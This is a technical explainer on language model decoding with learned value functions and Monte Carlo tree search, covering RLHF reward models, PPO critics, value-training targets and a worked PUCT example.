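# Tree search guided by a learned value function in language model decoding and alignment training

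## Text generation as a series of choices

Value-guided tree search is a method of generating text with a language model. A language model ordinarily adds one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and never revises the tokens it has already added. Value-guided search adds a second trained model, called a value function, which takes an unfinished text and predicts how good the finished text will be. A search procedure explores several possible continuations and compares their predicted outcomes before choosing the next piece of text. The combination of search and a value function comes from game-playing programs, above all AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 to play chess, shogi and Go. Researchers began applying it to language in the early 2020s. They have used it to solve mathematical problems, to steer text toward what people prefer, and to produce better training data for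 the language model itself.

### How a language model produces text

For any stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on everything before it:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Choosing a token from these probabilities requires a decoding rule. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) surveys the common ones. Some look for the most probable text and others draw text at random.

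Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It takes little computation, but it can miss the most probable answer, because a slightly less probable first token may lead to much more probable ones later. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping $K$ partial texts instead of one. At each step, it extends each text with every possible next token, scores each extension by its total probability, and keeps the best $K$. With $K=1$, beam search is the same as greedy decoding.

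Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to its probability. Users usually adjust the probabilities first. They can divide the model's raw scores by a constant called the temperature, which shifts probability toward the most probable tokens when it is below 1. Top-k sampling draws only from the $k$ most probable tokens, while nucleus sampling (also called top-p) draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen $p$. A continuation sampled this way from the current point to the end of the text is called a rollout.

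In open-ended writing, a more thorough search for probable text produces worse text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had OpenAI's GPT-2 Large continue a news story about English-speaking unicorns. Beam search with 32 partial texts repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Unrestricted sampling drifted into gibberish, which they attribute to tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens that are, taken together, drawn too often. Narrow beams still do well in translation, where the input leaves little freedom, but even there, Welleck and colleagues recount, an exact search for the most probable output often returned an empty string. Welleck and colleagues use the example of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which is very different from a typical sequence.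 If search is to improve generated text, it needs an objective other than probability.

All these rules work from left to right without knowing what will follow, so generation also needs a way to anticipate where a choice will lead. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) give the example of continuing "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ..." so that the result has a positive sentiment. Their language model had already been trained for positive sentiment, but its most probable next token was still "bad", which led to a negative continuation. When they added PPO-MCTS, a search method that looks a few tokens ahead and evaluates the partial texts it reaches, the choice changed to "person" and the continuation was positive. "Bad" is a reasonable next word, and the model was probably right that it is the most likely one, but the problem with choosing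 it only appears later in the sentence.

### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, has standard terms for this situation, which Liu and colleagues apply to text. The *state* is the prompt plus the text so far, and the *action* is the next token. The *policy* is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. Taking an action appends the token, which gives the next state with no element of chance. The finished text earns a *reward*, a number that measures how well it meets the goal. This setup is called a Markov decision process.

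*AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) presents a framework called TS-LLM, in which an action can be a single token or a sentence, such as one step of a mathematical solution. The reward is zero at every step except the last, because most tasks lack large, high-quality collections of scores for intermediate steps. This causes much of the difficulty, since a 300-token answer gets only one score at the end, with no information about which of the 300 choices contributed to it.

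Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that many training methods treat the whole response to a prompt as one action and assign a reward only after the answer is complete. This simplification works well for some purposes, but it rules out tree search, which needs intermediate states at which to compare alternatives.

With the steps kept, the useful quantity is the *value* of a state, the reward to expect if the policy carries on from there:

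$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r \mid \text{start from } s \text{ and continue with policy } \pi\,\right]$$

If intermediate steps also carry rewards, $r$ becomes the sum of all the rewards, sometimes with later ones discounted. The direct way to estimate a state's value is to sample many rollouts from it and average their rewards. A quicker way is to train a model, called a value function, to predict that average.

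Some invented numbers for the sentence above may help. Let the reward be 1 for a positive ending and 0 otherwise. Suppose the policy gives "bad" a probability of 0.5, "person" 0.2, and all other tokens together 0.3. Suppose further that the policy goes on to reach a positive ending 10% of the time after "bad", 70% of the time after "person" and 40% of the time after the rest. The value of the prompt is then the average over the policy's own choices:

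$$0.5\times 0.1 + 0.2\times 0.7 + 0.3\times 0.4 = 0.31$$

Under the same policy, greedy decoding picks "bad", which lowers the expected reward to 0.1, while choosing by value picks "person", which raises it to 0.7.

A state's value depends on the policy that generates the rest of the text. The state after "bad" would have a higher value under a policy that was better at reaching a high reward from there. A value function therefore goes out of date when further training changes the policy, even if the reward stays fixed.

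### Rewards from human preferences

For sentiment, an automatic classifier can supply the reward. No one has a formula for "a helpful answer", and the usual substitute is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The best-known early recipe is the one for InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built at OpenAI from the GPT-3 language model. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that hired labelers had written. Then they showed labelers between four and nine model answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. From the rankings they trained a *reward model*, a language model with its output layer replaced so that it returns one number for a prompt and a response. The training fits the scores to the preferences through this rule:

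$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A labeler is expected to choose equally often between two answers with equal scores, and to choose an answer that leads by 2 points about 88% of the time. These predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them.

In the last step the policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to earn higher scores, while limiting how far any single update can move it. Left to itself this goes wrong, because the reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement and the policy can learn to exploit its mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtract a charge for moving away from the model they started with. The charge rests on the Kullback-Leibler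 (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the quantity to maximise becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the size of the KL penalty. (They also tried mixing in some ordinary pretraining, to stop the model from losing skills it already had.) The method had a large effect: labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

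The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form, which Welleck and colleagues give in their survey:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The target distribution multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. A large $\beta$ keeps the distribution close to the starting model, while a small $\beta$ lets the reward dominate. PPO approaches this distribution by changing the model's weights. Value-guided decoding instead leaves the weights unchanged and steers the choice of tokens toward high reward during generation.

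PPO produces a value model that can guide tree search. It trains this model alongside the policy to measure whether a choice turned out better or worse than expected. Ouyang and colleagues started theirs as a copy of the reward model. Most developers discard the value model after training and release only the policy, a practice that Liu and colleagues object to in the title of their paper.

Reward models and value models both take in text and return a number, so they are easy to confuse. A reward model scores a finished text, while a value model predicts the reward an unfinished text will receive if a particular policy completes it. A reward model can also be run on half a sentence, but its training data usually contained no half sentences, and its score doesn't reflect how the policy is likely to continue. When Liu and colleagues replaced the value model with the reward model in their search,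 fewer continuations reached the target sentiment and the text became less fluent. On a second task, generating replies for a helpful and harmless chatbot, the same swap lowered the average reward from 1.75 to 1.70, slightly below the policy's average of 1.72 without search.

### AlphaZero, and what changes with text

AlphaZero has three parts. In the account of Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, one neural network takes a board position and returns both a probability for each move (the policy) and an estimate of the game's final result (the value). The third part is Monte Carlo tree search, which uses both outputs to explore lines of play from the current position and returns a new, better-informed set of move probabilities. Training starts from a network with random weights. The program plays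 against itself, running 800 simulations of the search for each move, and the rules of the game score the final position: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. The network then learns from two targets at once, through the loss

$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p}+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the value estimate $v$ toward the actual result $z$. The second pulls the network's move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ toward the search's probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the third keeps the weights $\theta$ small. A better network improves the next search, which then gives the network better targets. After nine hours and 44 million games of chess against itself, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage can't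 have come from looking at more of the tree.

AlphaZero relied on exact knowledge of the position that follows each move. Text generation offers the same certainty, because the next state is the old text plus one token. But text allows far more moves. AlphaZero's encoding allows for 4,672 moves in chess, most of them illegal in any given position, and 362 in Go, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and no rule forbids any of them. If the actions are sentences, a program can't list them all, so Feng and colleagues have the policy propose a handful at each point and search among those. The policy narrows the options considerably. Holtzman and colleagues found that the bulk of the probability usually falls on between one and a thousand tokens. But a search limited to the continuations the policy favors will miss any good continuation to which the policy assigns a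 very low probability.

Text generation also has no opponent. This simplifies the search, since a single policy makes every choice in the tree and no opposing move can refute a promising continuation. But it complicates training, because a language model needs a source of prompts, whereas AlphaZero could play unlimited new games against itself, an opponent of exactly its own strength. TS-LLM takes its prompts from an existing training set for each task.

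The largest difference between chess and text generation is how the result is judged. The rules of chess determine with certainty whether a position is checkmate. Some language tasks come close to this, such as mathematical problems with known answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how training on such checkable rewards has joined RLHF as a standard stage in making language models. But the answers are known only for the training problems. A user's new question has no known answer to check against, so Feng and colleagues train an outcome reward model to estimate whether a finished answer is correct.

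When text is judged by human preferences, a learned reward model scores even the finished text, and it was trained on the choices of people who don't fully agree. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside the training group about 70% of the time. Since that is close to the labelers' own rate of agreement, such data may not produce a much better reward model. Unlike checkmate in an AlphaZero search, which is a win by the rules of chess, a high reward in a language search shows only that a fallible model scored the text highly. The more extensive the search, the more chances it has to come across that model's mistakes.

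## Training a model to score unfinished text

A value function for text is usually a language model with a different output. In TS-LLM, Feng and colleagues start from the policy's own network, a transformer, and add a small layer that returns one number at each token position. The transformer computes each position from only the tokens up to that point, so the number at position 40 is a prediction made from the first 40 tokens. One pass over a finished answer therefore gives a value for every unfinished version of it, and a 300-token answer supplies 300 training examples, though they are far from independent. When the search adds a whole sentence at each step, the value of a partial answer is the number at its last token.

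Training pulls these numbers toward targets by squared error:

$$L(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(v_\phi(s_t)-z_t\big)^2\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the network's weights, $\mathcal{D}$ is a collection of sampled answers, $s_t$ is the prompt plus the first $t$ pieces of an answer, $v_\phi(s_t)$ is the prediction, and $z_t$ is the target. The quality of the result depends mostly on how the developer computes the targets and which texts go into $\mathcal{D}$.

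### Monte Carlo and temporal-difference targets

The simplest target is the reward that the finished answer received. This is the Monte Carlo target, and it is the same for every prefix of that answer. That looks crude: if a solution has eleven good steps and a slip in the twelfth, all the good prefixes get the label "wrong" as well. It works because squared error is smallest at the average. Suppose the policy completes one unfinished solution eight times and gets six right, with reward +1, and two wrong, with reward −1. The total loss for a prediction $v$ is

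$$6\,(1-v)^2+2\,(-1-v)^2$$

which is lowest at $v=(6-2)/8=0.5$. On this scale, 0.5 means a 75% chance of a right answer.

Eight rollouts is a small sample. If the true value is 0.5, the standard error of the average is about 0.3, so an estimate of 0.25 or 0.75 would be common. In ordinary training data, most prefixes beyond the first few words occur only once, with a single label of +1 or −1, so the network has to estimate the average by generalising from similar prefixes.

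A temporal-difference (TD) target uses the model's own later prediction in place of the final reward. Once the policy has added another sentence, the current model assigns the longer text a value $v(s_{t+1})$. Since the new sentence earned no reward of its own, that value becomes the target for $s_t$. Suppose the model assigned a value of 0.8 after the next sentence in one of the two failed rollouts. The Monte Carlo target for the original prefix is −1, and the TD target is 0.8. The TD target is less noisy because it doesn't depend on how the rest of the text happens to be sampled. But it is only as good as the model's prediction, which is bad early in training.

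A method called TD(λ) blends the two, with a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$z_t=(1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{T-t-1}\lambda^{n-1}\,v(s_{t+n})+\lambda^{T-t-1}\,r$$

At $\lambda=0$ the target depends only on the next prediction, and at $\lambda=1$ only on the final reward $r$. In the example, if the rollout had two sentences left and $\lambda$ were 0.5, the target would be $0.5\times0.8+0.5\times(-1)=-0.1$. The weight on the real outcome shrinks quickly with distance from the end. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) calculate in *VAPO* that at the common setting of $\lambda=0.95$, it shrinks by a factor of $0.95^{100}\approx0.006$ over 100 tokens. The targets for early tokens in a long answer therefore come almost entirely from other predictions. Feng and colleagues used plain Monte Carlo targets for their mathematics and logic tasks.

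### Where the training texts come from

TS-LLM gets its training texts by sampling from a fine-tuned policy. For GSM8K, which has about 7,500 grade-school word problems for training, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA2-7B for three passes through the data and saved the model after each pass. They sampled 100 answers per problem from each saved model, removed duplicates, checked the rest against the known answers and kept 17 per model, or at most 51 per problem. They did the same for Game24, a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24. For PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, they sampled 50 answers per problem from the first saved model only, because the later ones had overfitted. Their preference task has no right answers, so they used a public reward model to score 50 responses to each of 30,000 prompts, about 1.5 million texts in all.

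Feng and colleagues trained the outcome reward model (ORM) on the same data as the value function. The two models' roles overlap because both have the same target at the last token of a finished answer. Feng and colleagues describe them as a shared network in one place and as separate networks in another.

They also tested how much the training data matters. The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K for three versions of the data. In the ORM column, the policy samples ten answers, and a vote using the ORM's scores picks one. In the next column, the program takes the sentence with the highest value at each step, and in the last it runs an AlphaZero-like tree search.

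| Training data | Vote weighted by ORM | Highest value at each step | AlphaZero-like search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 answers per problem, last saved model | 55.5 ± 0.6 | 50.0 ± 0.3 | 49.7 ± 1.1 |
| 50 answers per problem, last saved model | 55.3 ± 0.5 | 52.7 ± 0.8 | 52.7 ± 0.8 |
| Up to 51 per problem, all three saved models | 55.9 ± 0.7 | 52.5 ± 1.3 | 51.9 ± 0.6 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the ORM benefits from diverse data and the value function from as much data as possible. Roughly tripling the data added about 3 points with either way of using the value function, more than the variation between runs, which supports the claim about quantity. But the three ORM scores lie within 0.6 points of each other, and each has an error bar about that wide, so they don't support the claim about diversity.

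The value model left over from PPO, usually called the critic, is a ready-made alternative. Feng and colleagues used one for chess endgames, where they took a critic that other researchers had already trained and released. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, note that a critic can start as a copy of the fine-tuned policy if there is no reward model to copy. Either way, it learns by squared error against the rewards of the policy's own responses, and PPO uses its predictions to compute each token's advantage, which is roughly how much the token raised the expected reward:

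$$A(s_t,a_t)=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Tokens with a positive advantage become more probable. Such a critic is attractive for search because it was trained alongside the policy to the end, so its values refer to the policy that will generate the text. But it takes a lot of memory. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the critic for a 7-billion-parameter model, including its optimizer data, at 112 GB. Many developers have since moved to methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. These methods need no critic, so they leave no value model to reuse. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) proposes a substitute that needs fewer resources and estimates value from the policy's own internal states.

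Training data can also come from cutting existing solutions at random points and completing them. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this for reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning has no obvious division into steps, and labelling every line would take a lot of work. They filtered a public set of 94,000 mathematics problems down to 50,000 with checkable answers. For each problem, they sampled 14 solutions from four sizes of DeepSeek's small reasoning models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters), cut each solution at four random places, and had the 1.5-billion model write a completion from each cut, giving 56 completions per problem. They dropped the problems on which all 56 failed, about a tenth, and kept 2.5 million completions with more than 30 billion tokens.

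The value network assigns probabilities to three outcomes (right, wrong, and unfinished at the length limit), and the value is the probability of "right". Training uses cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, which earlier work had found to lead to better decisions than squared error. When the reward is either right or wrong, both losses are minimized by predicting the true probability of success.

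Cutting up solutions from several models trains the value model on unfinished texts that the 1.5-billion-parameter policy would seldom write by itself, some of which a search is likely to reach. But that policy wrote every completion, so the value is the chance that the 1.5-billion policy will finish correctly. Wang, Zhou and colleagues still used the same value model to guide larger policies, and this clearly beat majority voting at 7 billion parameters and slightly beat it at 14 billion.

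### Value under a KL penalty

So far, value has meant $V^{\pi}(s)$, the average reward when a particular policy $\pi$ writes the rest. With a KL penalty there is another quantity to consider, the *soft value*. It measures how much reward the best possible policy could get from $s$, after paying the penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$V_{\text{soft}}(s)=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\big]$$

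This follows from the best policy under the penalty, which multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The expectation in the formula is the average of that factor over all the ways the starting model might finish $s$. Comparing the average before and after a token $a$ gives the best policy's probability for that token:

$$\pi^{*}(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{V_{\text{soft}}(s,a)-V_{\text{soft}}(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

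Search is useful because learned value functions are imperfect, and looking further ahead may correct some of their errors. With a perfect soft value function, search would be unnecessary, because sampling one token at a time from the probabilities adjusted by that function would already produce the distribution that RLHF aims for.

If the starting model wrote the same eight rollouts, the ordinary value is 0.5, while the soft value is about 0.76 at $\beta=1$ and 0.97 at $\beta=0.1$. The soft value is higher because a policy with only a small penalty for moving away from the starting model can favor the continuations that succeed. As $\beta$ grows, the soft value falls toward 0.5.

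If every answer is either right or wrong, the average and the soft value rank prefixes the same way, since both rise with the starting model's chance of success. The rankings can differ with graded rewards, such as those from a preference model. Suppose one opening always leads to a reward of 0.6, while another leads to 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The average is higher for the first opening (0.6 versus 0.5), but at $\beta=0.1$ the soft value is higher for the second (0.93 versus 0.6).

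A critic trained during PPO may predict neither of these. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that some implementations subtract the KL penalty from the reward, while others add it to the policy's loss. If the penalty is in the reward, the critic learns to predict the final reward minus the penalties still to come under the current policy. That would equal the soft value only if PPO had reached the best policy.

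### Comparing one step with another

A tree search has to choose between several continuations of the same text, so a value model for search must above all rank them correctly. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested how well PPO's critics do this. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, and estimated the true value at each reasoning step by averaging 256 rollouts. They sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave its highest value to the best one. For most of training, the critic did about as well as random guessing, which would be right one time in five, and it improved only slightly.

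The critic's individual values were also poor. The share within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to 65%, and the critic often gave high values to states from which the policy nearly always failed. Its errors grew as a solution went on, although the outcome might seem easier to predict near the end. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic had memorised how training solutions begin and did poorly on the more varied later steps. Averaging nine new rollouts from each state, as VinePPO does instead of using a critic, identified the best step with high accuracy throughout, so the candidates weren't simply too alike to tell apart.

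Explained variance, the usual check on a critic, had not revealed this. It measures the share of the variation in rewards that the predictions account for, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. It was probably high because problems differ a lot in difficulty, while most individual steps hardly change the chance of success. A critic that ignored the solution and returned each problem's average success rate could have a high explained variance and still be useless for choosing between two next steps.

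This test used critics from PPO, and value models trained for search may do better. In TS-LLM, choosing the highest-valued of up to six candidate sentences at each step raised accuracy on GSM8K to 52.5%, from 41.4% with greedy decoding, so its value function can't be ranking them at random. However, GSM8K is easier than MATH, and TS-LLM's value function predicted the results of a policy that stayed fixed.

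Later work traced part of the trouble to the way PPO trains its critic. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) identified two problems with long answers. A critic copied from a reward model starts with a bias, because a reward model tends to score unfinished text too low. The final reward also fades over a long answer when $\lambda=0.95$. They therefore trained the critic on a frozen policy's rollouts before starting PPO, and kept $\lambda=1$ for the critic even when the policy's update used a smaller value. Both changes bring the critic's training closer to TS-LLM's.

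VAPO, from ByteDance, combines these remedies with five other changes. One sets the policy's $\lambda$ to $1-1/(0.05\,l)$, where $l$ is the length of the answer in tokens, so $\lambda$ rises from 0.98 at 1,000 tokens to 0.998 at 10,000. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition. Plain PPO scored 5%, DAPO, a leading method without a critic, scored 50%, and VAPO scored 60%. Leaving out the critic's early training cut VAPO's score to 11%, and returning to a single $\lambda$ for the critic and the policy cut it to 33%. A badly trained critic had evidently been ruining the policy's training. But these scores measure the policy and don't show that the repaired critic can rank alternative steps.

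In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) froze a policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success, ten times at each size. The average error was about the same at every size, but individual critics' errors varied sharply with the random seed. This suggests that the changing policy isn't the only difficulty, and that a bigger critic doesn't fix the problem. They suspect that an ordinary critic has too little computation available. Judging whether a half-finished solution will succeed may require working through the rest, and a single pass through a network allows only a fixed number of layers for that.

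Their own critic writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10, and they report that it estimates values and ranks actions better. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent success rate, because even GPT-5 predicted poorly when given too little information about the policy. Such a critic would slow a tree search because it would have to write an analysis of every new node before scoring it.

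*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives critics the easier test of predicting whether the chance of success rose or fell between two points in a solution. Over the course of PPO training, the critic's agreement with estimates from rollouts fell from 50.3% to 45.9%, no better than chance. In one solution, the policy correctly wrote that $\sin^2 x=0$ but then gave $x=0$ as the only solution. The rollout estimate of its chance of success fell by 0.99, while the critic's value rose by 0.04.

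They then compared ways of training a critic for a fixed policy. Replacing squared error with cross-entropy made almost no difference (50.5% against 50.7%). Their own design, which computes each value as a running total of token-to-token changes, reached 52.7%, or 53.9% when they counted only changes distinguishable from noise in the rollouts. This critic is still a very weak predictor, but policies trained with it beat ordinary PPO by 7.0 and 8.4 points on a collection of reasoning benchmarks. A critic can, it seems, become much more useful for training a policy while remaining nearly useless for comparing nearby steps, so we probably can't infer much from VAPO's results about how well its critic would guide a search.

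Critics seem to do better at coarser judgements. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a frozen critic scored cut-off solutions about as accurately as complete ones, though only with 4-billion-parameter models and in mathematics. *S3AC* (2026) reports that training with a critic beat a GRPO-style method on all seven benchmarks for a 35-billion-parameter model and on all five for a 397-billion-parameter model. Telling a promising attempt from a failing one should be easier than ranking five possible next sentences from the same point, because whole attempts differ more. If so, search should work better when it compares long stretches of text rather than short ones. This fits the results of Wang, Zhou and colleagues, whose search worked best when it compared blocks of 4,096 tokens.

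## How Monte Carlo tree search picks the next piece of text

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) combines many predictions from a value model, some of them for texts several steps further on, because a single prediction is a weak basis for choosing between two similar continuations. The program builds a tree with the text so far at its root. Each branch adds one piece, either a token or a sentence, and leads to a node that represents the longer text. In each simulation, the program moves from the root down to a new node and back. After a set number of simulations, it chooses a branch at the root, adds that branch's piece to the text, and searches for the next one.

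### The four steps of a simulation

Each simulation begins by selecting a node to evaluate. Starting at the root, the program follows the highest-scoring branch at each node until it reaches a node it hasn't visited before. AlphaZero, TS-LLM and PPO-MCTS all compute the scores with versions of a rule called PUCT:

$$\text{score}(s,a)=Q(s,a)+c\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $s$ is the text at the current node and $a$ is a piece that could come next. $Q(s,a)$ is the average value from earlier simulations that added $a$ to $s$. The *prior* $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the policy's probability for $a$. $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the node, and $N(s,a)$ is the number that continued with $a$. The constant $c$ scales the second term, the exploration bonus.

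The bonus is largest for probable pieces with few visits. A branch's first visit halves its bonus, while visits to other branches slowly raise it again through $\sqrt{N(s)}$. Early simulations therefore mostly follow the policy, and later ones depend more on the values. The right $c$ depends on the scale of the values. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 to 4 as the typical range for mathematics and logic. Feng and colleagues used about 3 for GSM8K, Game24 and their preference task, and 0.3 for PrOntoQA. For chess endgames they set it to 0, so selection depended only on the values.

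The program then expands the new node. The policy assigns probabilities to what could follow the text at that node. PPO-MCTS adds a branch for each of the $k$ most probable tokens, with $k$ between 10 and 50 depending on the task. When the pieces are sentences, TS-LLM samples several from the policy and drops the duplicates. All these branches start unvisited.

In the third step, the value model evaluates the new node. If the text there is complete, the node can't be expanded further, and the true reward can replace the prediction. TS-LLM uses the true reward where it has one and its outcome reward model otherwise. Liu and colleagues kept the value model's prediction even for finished texts on three of their four tasks, because computing the true reward would have required the same scorer or answer key they used to judge the results.

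Finally, the program backs up the new value $v$ along the path to the root. At each branch on the path, it adds one visit and updates a running mean:

$$N(s,a)\leftarrow N(s,a)+1,\qquad Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\frac{v-Q(s,a)}{N(s,a)}$$

The search passes $v$ up the tree unchanged because text generation has no opponent. In chess, the sign of $v$ has to change at every level, since a good position for one player is bad for the other.

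PPO-MCTS also subtracts the KL penalty for each token on the path, to match the rewards used to train the value model. If the trained policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the starting model gives it 0.2, the penalty at Liu and colleagues' setting of $\beta=0.15$ is $0.15\ln 3\approx0.16$. On the chatbot task they had to leave the penalty out, because their PPO training had rescaled the rewards by factors they could no longer recover. They warn that leaving it out raises the risk of reward hacking, in which the program finds text that scores well only because of the scorer's mistakes.

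Some systems back up something other than the mean. Wei and colleagues list the maximum as the usual choice for writing code, where tests can check the result and one working program is enough. The mean has a drawback for text, because a poor continuation lowers the estimate for everything above it even though the policy could avoid that continuation. But taking the maximum of a fallible model's predictions tends to select the most overestimated one, and averaging partly protects against that.

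### A worked example

Suppose the policy is choosing among three tokens, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The value model's predictions for the text after each token are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, but the program only obtains a prediction when it visits that token. The root's value is 0.3, which is also the estimate for any unvisited branch. The constant $c$ is 1, and the root's own evaluation counts as its first visit. (Otherwise, $N(s)$ and every bonus would be zero in the first simulation.) The table shows the three scores before each simulation.

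| Simulation | A | B | C | Branch taken | New value | Mean for that branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | A | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.44 | B | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.47 | B | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.50 | B | 0.5 | 0.60 |

In the first simulation all three estimates are equal, so the program visits A, which has the highest prior. A's value is 0.2. In the second simulation, A's score is $0.2+0.6\times\sqrt{2}/2=0.62$ and B's is $0.3+0.3\times\sqrt{2}=0.72$, so the program visits B, whose value is 0.6. The third and fourth simulations go through B to two deeper nodes, whose values are 0.7 and 0.5. B's mean value is then $(0.6+0.7+0.5)/3=0.6$.

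The final counts are one visit to A, three to B and none to C, so the search picks B instead of the token with the highest policy probability. Picking the token with the highest value would also have given B here. The search has an advantage when the first prediction for a token is too high. If the first deeper node under B had scored 0.1 instead of 0.7, B's mean would have dropped to 0.35, and the fourth simulation would have gone back to A.

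To choose the token, the program turns the visit counts at the root into probabilities, scaled so that they add up to 1:

$$P(a)\;\propto\;N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$$

The temperature $\tau$ works much as it does in ordinary sampling. At $\tau=1$ the probabilities are 25% for A and 75% for B. At $\tau=2$ they are 37% and 63%, and as $\tau$ approaches zero the program always takes B. C has no visits, so it can't be chosen at any temperature. When Feng and colleagues wanted one answer per problem, they took the most visited branch. Liu and colleagues wanted varied continuations for their sentiment task, so they started at $\tau=2$ and lowered it to zero over each text.

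Choosing the branch with the most visits, rather than the highest mean value, makes the search less likely to follow a single prediction that is too high. If the value model wrongly gives a branch 0.9, the search runs more simulations through it, and their results usually lower the mean before the branch has collected many visits. The rule also delays the search when the 0.9 is correct but the branch is found late, because the branch still has to collect visits.

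### Why a value model replaces finishing each text

The older way to evaluate a new node is to run a rollout from it and use the result. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, explains that AlphaZero uses its value network where finishing the game would take too much computation. Finishing a text for every evaluation would nearly always take too much. Liu and colleagues allowed their chatbot replies of up to 256 tokens and ran 20 simulations for each token, or 5,120 simulations for a full-length reply. A value model needs only one prediction per simulation, whereas a rollout from every new node would add about 128 tokens on average, or about 650,000 tokens for a single reply.

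Rollouts are also noisy. If the values in the example are chances of success, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, one rollout from A and one from B would put B ahead only 48% of the time. They would tie 44% of the time, and A would be ahead the other 8%.

More rollouts from the same node reduce the noise in its estimated value, while querying the value model again returns the same number. The search can correct a bad prediction only by looking at later nodes, and the model may well make the same mistake there. A value model cuts computation enough to make the search practical, but a poor one, such as the PPO critic that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested, may guide the search worse than a handful of rollouts would.

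### Why PPO-MCTS changes the starting estimate

PUCT needs a value estimate for branches the program hasn't tried. The usual choice is zero, which suits chess, where results run from −1 to +1 and zero is a draw. Liu and colleagues found that zero worked badly with a value model from PPO, whose estimates can be in the tens. The estimates can be this large partly because some versions of PPO rescale the rewards so that their standard deviation over all tokens is 1. Nearly all tokens have rewards close to zero, so the rescaling can greatly enlarge the reward for the final one.

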